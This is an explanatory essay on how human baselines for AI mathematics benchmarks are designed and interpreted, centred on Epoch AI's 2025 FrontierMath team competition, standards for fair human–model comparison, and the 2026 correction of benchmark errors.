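# Designing human baselines for AI mathematics benchmarks

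## What a human baseline is and which choices set its value

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on benchmark problems under stated conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score means little without some idea of how people do. A model that solves 22% of a set of mathematics problems might be far behind a good student or ahead of most professors. How the model appears to compare with people depends on whom the researchers recruited, how much time they gave them and what help they allowed.

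Much of the evidence in mathematics concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI maintains. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced it as a collection of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

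To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose three teams of four second-year mathematics students each get two hours to work on the same ten problems. Team A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, Team B solves 1, 2 and 4, and Team C solves 1 and 5. An AI model attempts the whole set twice, solving problems 1 and 2 the first time and 1 and 3 the second.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the invented study |
|---|---|---|
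| Benchmark | A fixed set of problems with a scoring rule | 10 problems at 1 point each, so 4 correct answers score 4/10 = 40% |
| Human baseline | The measured performance of a stated group on benchmark problems under stated conditions | 3/10 = 30% for Team A, four second-year students with two hours |
| Participant profile | The training and experience of those who take part | 12 second-year students, 0 olympiad medallists |
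| Nominal time budget | The time limit that the organisers announce, which may differ from the time people actually work | 120 minutes announced; a team that leaves after 90 has used 90/120 = 75% |
| Person-minutes per problem | Minutes allowed, times team size, divided by the number of problems set | 120 × 4 ÷ 10 = 48 |
| Non-AI tools | Programming languages, computer algebra systems, reference search and similar aids, without generative AI | A short program that counts the primes below 1,000,000 (there are 78,498) |
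| Session conditions | Everything about how the organisers run a sitting: room, supervision, instructions, breaks, actual working time | A 10-minute break inside the two hours leaves 120 − 10 = 110 minutes |
| Team average | The mean share of problems solved per team | (3/10 + 3/10 + 2/10) ÷ 3 ≈ 27% |
| Combined coverage | The share of problems that at least one person or team in the study solved | Problems 1 to 5, so 5/10 = 50% |
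| pass@k | The share of problems that a solver gets right in at least one of k attempts | Problems 1, 2 and 3 over two attempts, so pass@2 = 3/10 = 30% |
| pass@1 | The same share with a single attempt | 2/10 = 20% |
| Token budget | The amount of text a model may read and generate while working on a problem, counted in word fragments called tokens | 1,000,000 tokens for each of 10 problems allows 10,000,000 in all |

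The team average of 27% and the combined coverage of 50% in this study come from the same set of solutions, counted differently. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a similar gap in a real team competition, where the team average was 19% and combined coverage was about 35%. The AI model o4-mini-medium scored 22%, between the two. Epoch AI likens the combined coverage of its eight teams to pass@8, whereas the model had only one attempt.

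Models gain from pooling too. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, a benchmark that runs from olympiad to research-level problems, gave each model three attempts and reported the results in two ways. Write c(i, j) = 1 if attempt j at problem i is correct and 0 otherwise, with N problems in all:

- avg@3 = (1/N) × the sum over all problems of [c(i,1) + c(i,2) + c(i,3)] ÷ 3
- pass@3 = (1/N) × the number of problems where at least one of the three values is 1

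Avg@k, the mean score over k attempts, is a steadier estimate of pass@1, while pass@k is the model's own combined coverage, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. On Soohak's 340 Challenge problems, Gemini-3-Pro had an avg@3 of 30.4% and a pass@3 of 44.1%. The gap between the two depends on how much the sets of problems solved in each attempt overlap. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and four of those were the same in both, so its pass@2 was eight of 48.

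### Four uses of a baseline

Researchers collect baselines for at least four purposes, and a study that serves one of them well may be nearly useless for another.

The most modest purpose of a human baseline is to show that people can solve the problems at all. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of short tasks that are supposed to be easy for people, gave each of 315 candidate tasks to four people who had neither written nor reviewed it. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The organisers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four people had solved. On the 136 tasks in the final benchmark, 90.8% of the answers were right. The selection rule alone guarantees at least 75%, so this figure should not be read as an ordinary measure of ability.

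Testing whether hard mathematics problems are solvable requires the best specialists available, with as much time as they want. One correct solution shows that a problem is solvable, so the right statistic is combined coverage, the share of problems that at least one participant solves. Failure is harder to interpret, because the results look the same whether a problem is too hard for every participant or has a wrong answer key. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in roughly one problem in 20. The revision that Epoch AI released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

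A human baseline used as a reference for difficulty doesn't need the best participants, but readers must know who took part, and groups can be meaningfully compared only if they work under the same conditions. Son and colleagues recruited five teams, from olympiad medallists to published researchers, because they judged that one expert profile could not characterise a benchmark with such a wide range. For tests of general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for everyday reasoning, but such a sample would presumably score close to zero on graduate-level mathematics, so its results would not distinguish hard problems from very hard ones.

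The third use is to support a claim that a model surpasses people. This use puts the heaviest demands on a study because carelessness makes the claim easier to support. Tired or poorly motivated participants score low, so the model can beat them more easily. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, warns about this problem and mentions extra time, relevant tools and financial rewards as ways to get people's best work. The claim also has to specify which people the model surpasses. A study showing that a model beats the average team of strong undergraduates can't establish that it beats every specialist in the subject, because that would require a study with those specialists in it.

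People work under a time limit and models under a token budget, and Son and colleagues caution that the two are not directly comparable. FrontierMath gives a model a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and there is no agreed way to convert that into hours of a mathematician's time. A model's score also depends on the test conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a more powerful internal set-up, more computation and a different subset of problems as possible reasons why OpenAI's scores for its own models differed from Epoch AI's.

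The last use is to convert problems into human working time, so that researchers can say a model does work that would take a person three hours. This requires individuals with the relevant training who work alone until they finish, and a record of the minutes they actually spent. Researchers also need to account for people who give up, because averaging only the successful attempts makes the problem look quicker than it is. Person-minutes per problem can't replace this record, because they measure the time the organisers allowed and don't show how a team divided its time.

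There is little good data on how long people take to complete long tasks. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski estimates that one coding task would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI, but he calls this an extremely speculative personal guess. FrontierMath's "hours or days" is longer than the one figure available from its human competition, where participants who answered a survey reported a mean of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, according to Epoch AI. Neither figure is the solving time of a typical problem. The 40 minutes come from a timed contest with 23 problems, and participants may well have preferred the problems they solved quickly.

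### The choices that set the number

Whatever the baseline's purpose, the organisers have to make the same seven choices, beginning with the participant profile. This determines which problems participants can solve at all, since someone who has never studied algebraic geometry will not learn it in an afternoon. The time budget determines how many of those problems they finish, and a short one favours quick solvers over people who do better with more time on each problem. Non-AI tools change which problems are hard. A computer algebra system does in seconds a calculation that might take an hour by hand, and reference search lets a strong student look up some of what they haven't memorised.

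If participants can use AI, the baseline measures people working with an assistant rather than people alone. The FrontierMath competition and the Soohak sessions both banned AI help, but not every baseline does. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task within a soft limit of four hours and let them use the coding assistant Claude Code. Their scores reflect fairly well how such work is now done, but are a poor guide to what either person could do unaided. In mathematics, the share of preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Unaided people are still the right comparison for a claim that models surpass people, but they are becoming less representative of working mathematicians.

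Session conditions affect how hard people try and how much of the allotted time they use. Son and colleagues report that their conditions were not fully standardised, and that this may have added variance to the scores. The choice between teams and individuals changes both the knowledge available and the person-minutes spent on each problem, so a team's score does not show how able any one person is. All-or-nothing scoring gives zero to a sound argument with a slip in its final line, while a human judge might give it most of the marks. Pooling can nearly double a result, as it did for the FrontierMath teams.

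### Baselines after the models pulled ahead

In November 2024 no leading model could solve more than 2% of FrontierMath. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the benchmark's Tier 4. The same model holds the record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks, with 170 points in September 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts those two newer models at the top of Epoch AI's general index.

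Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, had already argued in May, in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), that the familiar recipe for a reasoning benchmark no longer works. The recipe called for text-only tasks that take a person hours at most, have easily graded answers, and are done better by human experts than by models. Burnham argues that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of these four features. Soohak, which came out the same month, is weak evidence against this. Its Challenge problems are text with short answers, and the best model averaged only 30.4%, but the leading models in that test, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, date from 2025, and other models' scores were still rising when they got more tokens. The Tier 4 result four months later supports Burnham's argument.

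Three of the four options still need people to measure against. Burnham suggests tasks with images, such as finding the step in a furniture manual that first uses each part. Top models scored around 40% on this task. Epoch AI has no strong human baseline for it, according to a footnote, only light experiments in which people seemed to manage in well under half an hour. Longer tasks again raise the question of human working time. For outputs that are hard to grade, Burnham suggests using existing human practice, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'.

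The fourth way is to stop assuming that experts outperform models and set problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI has since built a second benchmark of this kind, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 significant open problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left behind, and each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

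The human score on a benchmark of unsolved problems is zero because the problems were chosen for being unsolved, so nobody needs to be recruited to measure it. But that score doesn't show how much effort people have put into the problems. Epoch AI points out that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and were later solved with modest effort, by people or by AI, while others have occupied whole subfields. Bloom's selection uses expert judgement to account for this difference. The model's attempts have a price and a time limit, but nobody has counted the hours people have spent on the problems.

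## Theories of a fair comparison between people and models

Even if somebody counted the hours that people have spent on the Erdős problems, deciding how many of those hours match $300 and 72 hours of a model's work would still depend on what counts as a fair comparison. At least three standards are defensible: giving both sides identical conditions, letting each side work the way it normally does, or letting both spend the same amount of money.

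### Three standards and one problem

The argument for identical conditions is the same as for any exam. If a person and a model get the same problem, time and tools, a gap between their scores can't come from differences in the test. Researchers also have less room to pick conditions that favor the result they hope for. *AppSci-Bench* matched its human conditions to the AI agent's "as closely as practicable", letting participants question the same simulated business user and scoring their work by the same procedure.

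The same rule can disadvantage one side more than the other. A ban on reference search probably hurts a mathematician who half remembers a theorem more than a model trained on much of the literature. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) examines matches between people and game-playing programs and lists seven ways the sides can differ: what they perceive, how they act, their experience of the game, the knowledge others have compiled for them, their computing power, their exposure to emotion and fatigue, and their common sense. Equalising some of these would be pointless. A person placed the stones for the Go program AlphaGo, and a camera and a robotic arm would hardly have made it a better player. Equalising all seven would require a machine that was practically a human being, so Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison exists. Anyone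 who chooses identical conditions therefore still has to decide which conditions matter enough to equalise.

The second standard is to test people and models under their normal working conditions, which suits readers who want to know what each can do in practice. Mathematicians rarely spend four hours on a problem without books or software, and few people who use a model for research would deny it a programming language.

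Nobody has settled how much AI use is normal for a mathematician, and the norm is changing. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao: AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), Tao, a leading mathematician, was using AI for more mathematical tasks than a year earlier. Letting participants use AI in a human baseline may inflate the human score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges this for one group of tasks, on which people had eight hours and could use AI tools.

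The equal-cost standard suits someone with a fixed budget for solving a problem. It avoids arguments over tools, teamwork and repeated attempts, because each side buys whatever helps it most. Canaan and colleagues point out that cost matters when asking whether a machine could replace people, since nobody will replace a worker with something several times more expensive.

But which side does better can depend on the size of the budget. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark on replicating AI research papers, found this with a budget in hours instead of dollars. OpenAI's o1 led the human participants early on, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. Current models are far stronger than o1, but the same reversal happens whenever one side starts fast and the other keeps improving.

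Suppose a mathematician who charges $100 an hour and a model that costs $50 per attempt are both given a hard problem with a numerical answer. The percentages below, which are invented, are the chances of answering such a problem correctly.

| Standard | Mathematician | Model | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions: four hours, no tools, one answer | 25% | 40% | Model |
| Normal conditions | 75%, with 40 hours, computer algebra and a library | 60%, with one attempt, code and search | Mathematician |
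| Equal cost, $400 each | 35%, with 4 hours and the usual aids | 65%, with 8 attempts, submitting the commonest answer | Model |
| Equal cost, $4,000 each | 75%, with 40 hours and the usual aids | 68%, with 80 attempts, submitting the commonest answer | Mathematician |

The model gains little from the last 72 attempts because on some problems most of its attempts end in the same wrong answer. In the second row, the mathematician is more accurate, but the model costs far less per correct answer. Over many such problems, the mathematician costs $4,000 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $5,333 per correct answer and the model $50 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $83, about 1/64 as much. A company and its critics could therefore truthfully make opposite claims about whether its model beats mathematicians, depending on which comparison they use.

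An employer should look at the equal-cost row closest to their budget. Matching a claim about mathematical ability to a row is harder, because no row measures ability directly.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they expect things to fall. They still drop their toys as if they didn't know this, perhaps because their hands are clumsy.

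The same reasoning can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. With the vocal tract ruled out as the explanation, it became more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity.

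Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to take the same care, and suggests three ways to do it. His examples come from image recognition:

- **Limit machines like people.** Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. One team put a model of the human retina in front of such programs. To fool them, the researchers then had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.
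- **Limit people like machines.** Programs confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels as well, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each side its own version of the task.** Psychologists who study how rewards work give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Using dollars for all three would make the test identical and useless.

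Firestone would give people and models the same constraints where that is possible and helpful, in line with the identical-conditions standard. Otherwise he would adapt the test to each, which is closer to the normal-conditions standard.

A mathematician might fail to solve a problem in four hours because of a slip in a long calculation. Giving her a computer algebra system would show whether the calculation was the obstacle. If she still failed, she was more likely missing the idea. Similarly, if a model runs out of tokens, raising the limit would show whether it can get further.

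This works less well for mathematics than for gravity or grammar, because limited memory merely interferes with a test of grammar, whereas holding a long argument in one's head is arguably part of being good at mathematics. Canaan and colleagues observe a related double standard in games, where people admire a player who knows more or calculates further ahead but call the same advantages unfair in a machine. Researchers also risk explaining away every failure with one more constraint. Firestone answers that they should either test the constraint or argue that it doesn't matter. He also warns against the opposite bias, in which people compare an imagined skilled human on a good day with a machine in poor conditions.

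Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, turn Firestone's ideas into three principles for running a study. The principles are to design the task around the differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials that both sides complete, and follow good practice from psychology. Good practice includes pilot sessions, random order, participants from outside the research team, and a measure of how much people's scores vary.

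Cowley and colleagues tried this on one-shot learning, in which a person or program has to recognise a new kind of object after seeing one example. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so that nobody could draw on experience, and participants saw blurred reminders so that the test didn't depend on memory. On the hard trials, the program beat the 134 participants 79.6% to 71.9% when it had seen five examples of an object, but lost 36.7% to 70.4% when it had seen only one. Cowley and colleagues don't say the two sides were perfectly matched, and admit that some participants may just have compared the new object with the blurred pictures.

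Much of this advice carries over to mathematics benchmarks, but two parts don't. A mathematics benchmark can't use nonsense shapes to remove the effect of prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a large part of what it tests. Cowley and colleagues also suggest screening out trials that are so hard or frustrating that participants stop trying. Doing so would remove much of a benchmark made up of very hard problems and raise the human score.

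### Tao's olympiad

In July 2025, just after OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Tao wrote a series of posts about how much test conditions matter. He argued that a model's capability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets, and with how people report the results, so capability isn't a single quantity.

Tao illustrated this with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each country sends six students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper, and they may not talk to each other or to their team leader. Tao then imagined seven changes to this format, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The right-hand column below adds a counterpart in AI testing for each change.

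| Change to the contest | Counterpart when testing a model |
|---|---|
| Students get several days per problem, or months or years inside a time-acceleration machine | Running the model for longer or on more hardware |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a form that students find easier | Translating the problems into a formal language |
| Students may use calculators, computer algebra, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet | Code execution and search |
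| All six work on the same problem and share progress and dead ends | Parallel attempts that exchange partial results |
| The leader suggests good approaches and steers students away from bad ones | Hints in the prompt, or a person who steps in during the attempt |
| The leader submits only the best of the six solutions | Generating many solutions and submitting one |
| If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the team withdraws and nobody records that it took part | Leaving failed tests unpublished |

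The students still write every solution themselves, but Tao thinks that a student or team who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these formats. He therefore advised against simple comparisons between models, or between models and contestants, without a controlled test whose methods the competitors hadn't chosen. He also declined to comment on self-reported results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods before the contest.

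It is a thought experiment, so it can't show how much each change matters. The first five changes make problems easier to solve. Choosing the best of six solutions improves the submission without making any student better, as the mathematician Emily Riehl also argued in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025). The silent withdrawal leaves every published score accurate but distorts the overall picture, because readers never learn how many attempts failed. Tao (2026) returned to this problem in January, calling the reluctance to report negative results one of the biggest biases in estimates of how often AI tools succeed.

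One reply is that many of these aids are part of what a model is. Mowshowitz argues that it was fair if OpenAI's system ran many lines of reasoning in parallel, because AI systems can do this in the real world, just as people can fire many neurons at once. He adds that 99.99% of high school students would almost always score zero even with all of Tao's aids except proof assistants, internet searches and hints that give away the first point.

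That figure is a believable guess, and it supports the claim that the models did something impressive. But we can't use it to compare the models with medallists, who are in the remaining 0.01%. Mowshowitz accepts that the details matter for comparisons within a fairly narrow range of ability. A baseline of strong mathematicians is usually meant for that kind of comparison.

The reply also needs a limit. Canaan and colleagues connect it to the "extended mind", the philosophical idea that a notebook can be as much a part of someone's thinking as their memory. Taken to the extreme, this idea would let a person play against a program while using a copy of the same program as their notebook, so the program would choose every move on both sides.

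An aid can sensibly count toward a score if it would still be available for the next problem. Parallel attempts, code and automatic selection come with the system, so they belong in its score as long as the report includes their cost. If a score depends on an expert rewriting a particular problem or spotting a dead end, it belongs to the model and the expert together. By the same test, a mathematician's score can include help from their usual software but not a hint from the organisers.

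### Hours, tokens and money

Comparing people and models fairly is hard partly because we don't know how many tokens are equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time. Comparing clock time doesn't solve this, because a model's speed depends on its hardware and on how many attempts run at once. Ten one-hour attempts take one hour if run in parallel and ten if run in sequence, with the same tokens and the same answers.

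Tokens are a better measure of a model's effort, but their exchange rate with human time isn't constant. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared the two on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve with the help of programming. For each model they fitted the curve

tokens per correct answer = a × (human time)^b

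Human time is the average of the five fastest solvers' times. Tokens per correct answer include the tokens from failed attempts, because those also cost money. A typical failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as a typical successful one. A fixed exchange rate between tokens and human time would require b = 1. For 20 of the 25 model set-ups, b was below 1, so token use grew more slowly than human time.

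For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the exponent b was 0.644. The curve gives roughly 13,000 tokens for a problem that takes the fastest people six minutes, and 59,000 for one that takes them an hour. If tokens rose in proportion to time, the hour-long problem would take about 130,000, more than twice the curve's estimate. When human time rises tenfold, tokens rise 4.4-fold for GPT-5.4 and 2.9-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 18-fold for one agent built on Grok 4 Fast.

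Individual problems scatter widely around these curves, which exclude problems that a model solved in fewer than half its attempts. The human times run from publication, not from when a person started work. Companies also count tokens slightly differently. These are reasons to distrust the exact exponents, but none is evidence of a fixed rate.

Money gives people and models a common unit but doesn't solve the problem of comparing them fairly. The price of a token is a business decision that can change at any time, while a mathematician's hour might cost a consultant's fee, a student's wage, or nothing if they volunteer. It is also unclear whether to count the cost of training the model and, if so, whether to count the cost of the mathematician's education. Physical units have similar problems. Canaan and colleagues consider energy, but it is hard to separate the energy a person uses to play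 a game from the energy they use to stay alive. They think neurons and storage capacity are even harder to compare.

Researchers can report each side's resources in its own units. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends stating how much time people had and listing any important differences between the human test and the AI test. For a mathematics benchmark, researchers would report the people's time in minutes, team size, tools and pay, and the model's tokens, attempts, tools and price on a given date.

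A single score also doesn't show what more effort would have achieved. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats a model's score as a function of spending and describes two ways to summarise the resulting curve. One is to report the score at which the curve levels off, but this fails if the curve never levels off. The other is to report the spending needed to reach a target score, which is not finite for a model that never reaches it.

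Organisers could also plot a curve for the human baseline by recording when each correct answer comes in and calculating the score after one hour, two hours and four. The early part of the curve may understate what people would score in a one-hour test, because people who know they have four hours may start with a long problem that they would skip if they had only one.

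## The FrontierMath team competition of 2025

Epoch AI's human baseline for FrontierMath is a single point on such a curve, the share of problems that eight teams had solved when their time ran out. The teams competed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, from 12:30 to 5 pm. In its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI promised "rigorous human performance baselines". The resulting baseline was less rigorous than that, and Epoch AI gave most of the reasons when it published the scores.

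### Teams, tools and pay

About forty people took part, in teams of four or five. They had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example through a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. Epoch AI counted people as experts in a subject if, for instance, they named it as their preferred area and had a graduate degree in it or were working towards a PhD, so even a first-year doctoral student could qualify. Most teams had about as many undergraduates as experts, and most participants came from Boston's mathematical community, which has few specialists in analysis. The baseline is therefore a score for mixed teams mostly from one city, not for research mathematicians in general.

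Participants could use their laptops to search the internet and write code in any language. Epoch AI banned generative AI and contact with anyone outside the team. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model gets a Python tool with eight mathematical and scientific libraries, at most 30 seconds for each run of code, and no web search. If the 2025 test gave models the same tools, the human participants had a wider choice of tools.

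The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, which gave a team of four about 47 person-minutes per problem (270 × 4 ÷ 23) and a team of five about 59. A team of four had 18 person-hours in total. If each problem takes three person-hours, towards the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, that is enough for six problems, or 26% of the set, even if team members work separately and never fail. The competition problems may have taken less time than that, but the time limit alone could have kept the scores low. Epoch AI also thought that people might do much better with more time. The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

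Each participant was guaranteed $150, and the call for participants announced a prize pool of $10,000. Epoch AI later listed prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams, without saying whether each team or each member got that amount. The prizes would total only $2,200 if paid per team, but between $8,800 and $11,000 if paid per member, which fits the announced pool much better. The difference matters for motivation, because $1,000 shared among five people is $200 each, only $50 more than participants outside the winning teams received.

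### Problems and points

Epoch AI chose seven "general" problems that a smart undergraduate could attempt and sixteen "advanced" ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It dropped an eighth general problem because the problem's author was competing.

Epoch AI deliberately chose advanced problems that suited the experts who had signed up, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. FrontierMath covers most major branches of modern mathematics, and nobody knows all of them well. A team without a differential geometer would fail a problem in differential geometry however well its members reasoned. Epoch AI acknowledged that the selection helped the humans, and thought it very likely that AI systems were already superhuman on the full benchmark if knowledge counted too.

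The matching was incomplete, however, because every team had an expert in at least one field but none had experts in all four advanced fields. A team with two number theorists and no topologist could do little with the topology problems, even those that suited a topologist on another team. The choice of problems therefore raised the human score while the gaps in the teams' expertise lowered it, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

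Teams earned one point for each general problem they solved and two for each advanced problem. They earned another point for each of the five categories (general and the four advanced fields) in which they solved at least one problem. The maximum score was 7 + 16 × 2 + 5 = 44. Epoch AI designed this system to get answers across several fields, since teams might otherwise have worked mainly on the general problems.

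But the published baseline is the share of problems solved, and a team trying to win the prize was trying to maximise something else:

| Invented team | Competition points | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Solves four general problems | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4/23 ≈ 17% |
| Solves one problem in topology and one in number theory | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2/23 ≈ 9% |

The second team wins with half as many correct answers. Teams that responded to the incentive would have spent time on hard problems instead of easier ones, which probably reduced the average share solved. It is hard to estimate how much without a record of how each team divided its time.

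### What the teams and the model solved

The average team solved 19% of the problems, and team scores generally ranged from 13% to 26%. Together, the teams solved about 35%. o4-mini-medium, which Epoch AI then treated as the state of the art on FrontierMath, scored 22%.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 23 problems. Each team solved between three and six, with an average of 4.4, and together they solved eight different problems. The model solved five, about half a problem more than the average team. If we treat the 23 problems as a random sample, the standard error on the model's score is √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 23) ≈ 9 percentage points, three times its lead. Epoch AI called the two results roughly on par, which seems right.

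Every problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team. In preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50. Because OpenAI also makes o4-mini, the model could have had an advantage over people who were seeing the problems for the first time. Gemini's matching result is some evidence against this, but five problems are too few to settle the question.

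Most of the problems the teams solved needed little background. Epoch AI rated eight of the 23 problems as requiring undergraduate knowledge or less. The model and the average team each solved around half of these, and the teams together solved six. About forty people working for 4.5 hours solved only two of the other fifteen, which required more advanced knowledge. The results therefore give a fair amount of evidence about how such teams handle the easier part of FrontierMath, but very little about the harder part.

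Epoch AI thought the team average slightly underestimated human performance, because of the missing experts, and that the combined coverage overestimated it. It put human performance on the competition at 20% to 30%. This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. Its upper end also depends on how much the teams' successes overlapped, since eight teams succeeding independently would together have solved far more than 35%.

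### Reweighting to the full benchmark

The competition had a different mix of difficulty from FrontierMath as a whole, which at the time consisted of Tiers 1 to 3. To adjust for this, Epoch AI calculated the share solved in each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the full benchmark:

adjusted score = 0.20 × (share of Tier 1 solved) + 0.40 × (share of Tier 2 solved) + 0.40 × (share of Tier 3 solved)

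| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the full benchmark | Value of one solved problem after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, roughly undergraduate | 4 | 17% | 20% | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 percentage points |
| 2, roughly graduate | 3 | 13% | 40% | 40 ÷ 3 ≈ 13.3 percentage points |
| 3, roughly research | 16 | 70% | 40% | 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5 percentage points |

Before reweighting, each of the 23 problems was worth about 4.3 percentage points. Afterwards, one Tier 2 problem was worth more than five Tier 3 problems. Reweighting raised the team average from 19% to around 30% and combined coverage from 35% to 52%.

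Epoch AI gave only the totals, but the higher figure could arise if the teams together solved all four Tier 1 problems, two of the three in Tier 2 and two of the sixteen in Tier 3. These add up to the reported eight, and the adjusted score is 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16 ≈ 52%. The two Tier 2 problems contribute more than half of that score. If the teams had missed one of them, the score would have been 38%.

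Epoch AI could test this method on o4-mini-medium, which had already scored 19% on the full benchmark. Reweighting the model's competition result in the same way gave about 37%, so Epoch AI concluded that the adjustment might not be any good. It suggested that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were easier than others in the same tiers, which is plausible because Epoch AI had picked them to be accessible. The weights only adjust for how many problems come from each tier, so they can't correct for the choice of easier problems within a tier.

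Chance may also have contributed to the gap between 37% and 19%. The difference is 18 percentage points, less than the value of one and a half Tier 2 problems. Only three problems carry 40% of the weight, so one lucky or unlucky answer can change the estimate a great deal.

There is reason to doubt that the rest of the benchmark would be harder to the same degree for people and the model. It includes whole fields in which the participants had no expertise, while the model was trained on some material from all of them. Reducing the human figures in the same proportion as the model's, which would turn 30% into about 15% and 52% into about 27%, may therefore not give accurate estimates.

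Despite its doubts, Epoch AI called 30% to 50% the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark. The range is best understood as a guess about how teams would score if they had a suitable expert for every problem, and no such team took part. It is safer to cite the unadjusted 19% and 35%, with a description of the 23 problems.

Epoch AI also predicted that AI systems would unambiguously pass the 30–50% range by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI, which is within that range. By then, Epoch AI had raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The o4-mini-medium result from the spring predates that change, so the model, like the teams, may have scored lower than it would have with looser limits.

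### The correction of June 2026

A year after the competition, OpenAI found more errors in the benchmark than expected while testing its models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then began an independent audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for suspected errors and mathematicians checked them one by one. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

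The final count was higher. The second version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026, made these changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 128/300 ≈ 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 19/50 = 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 147/350 = 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". Models ranked in a similar order on the new version, but all scored higher.

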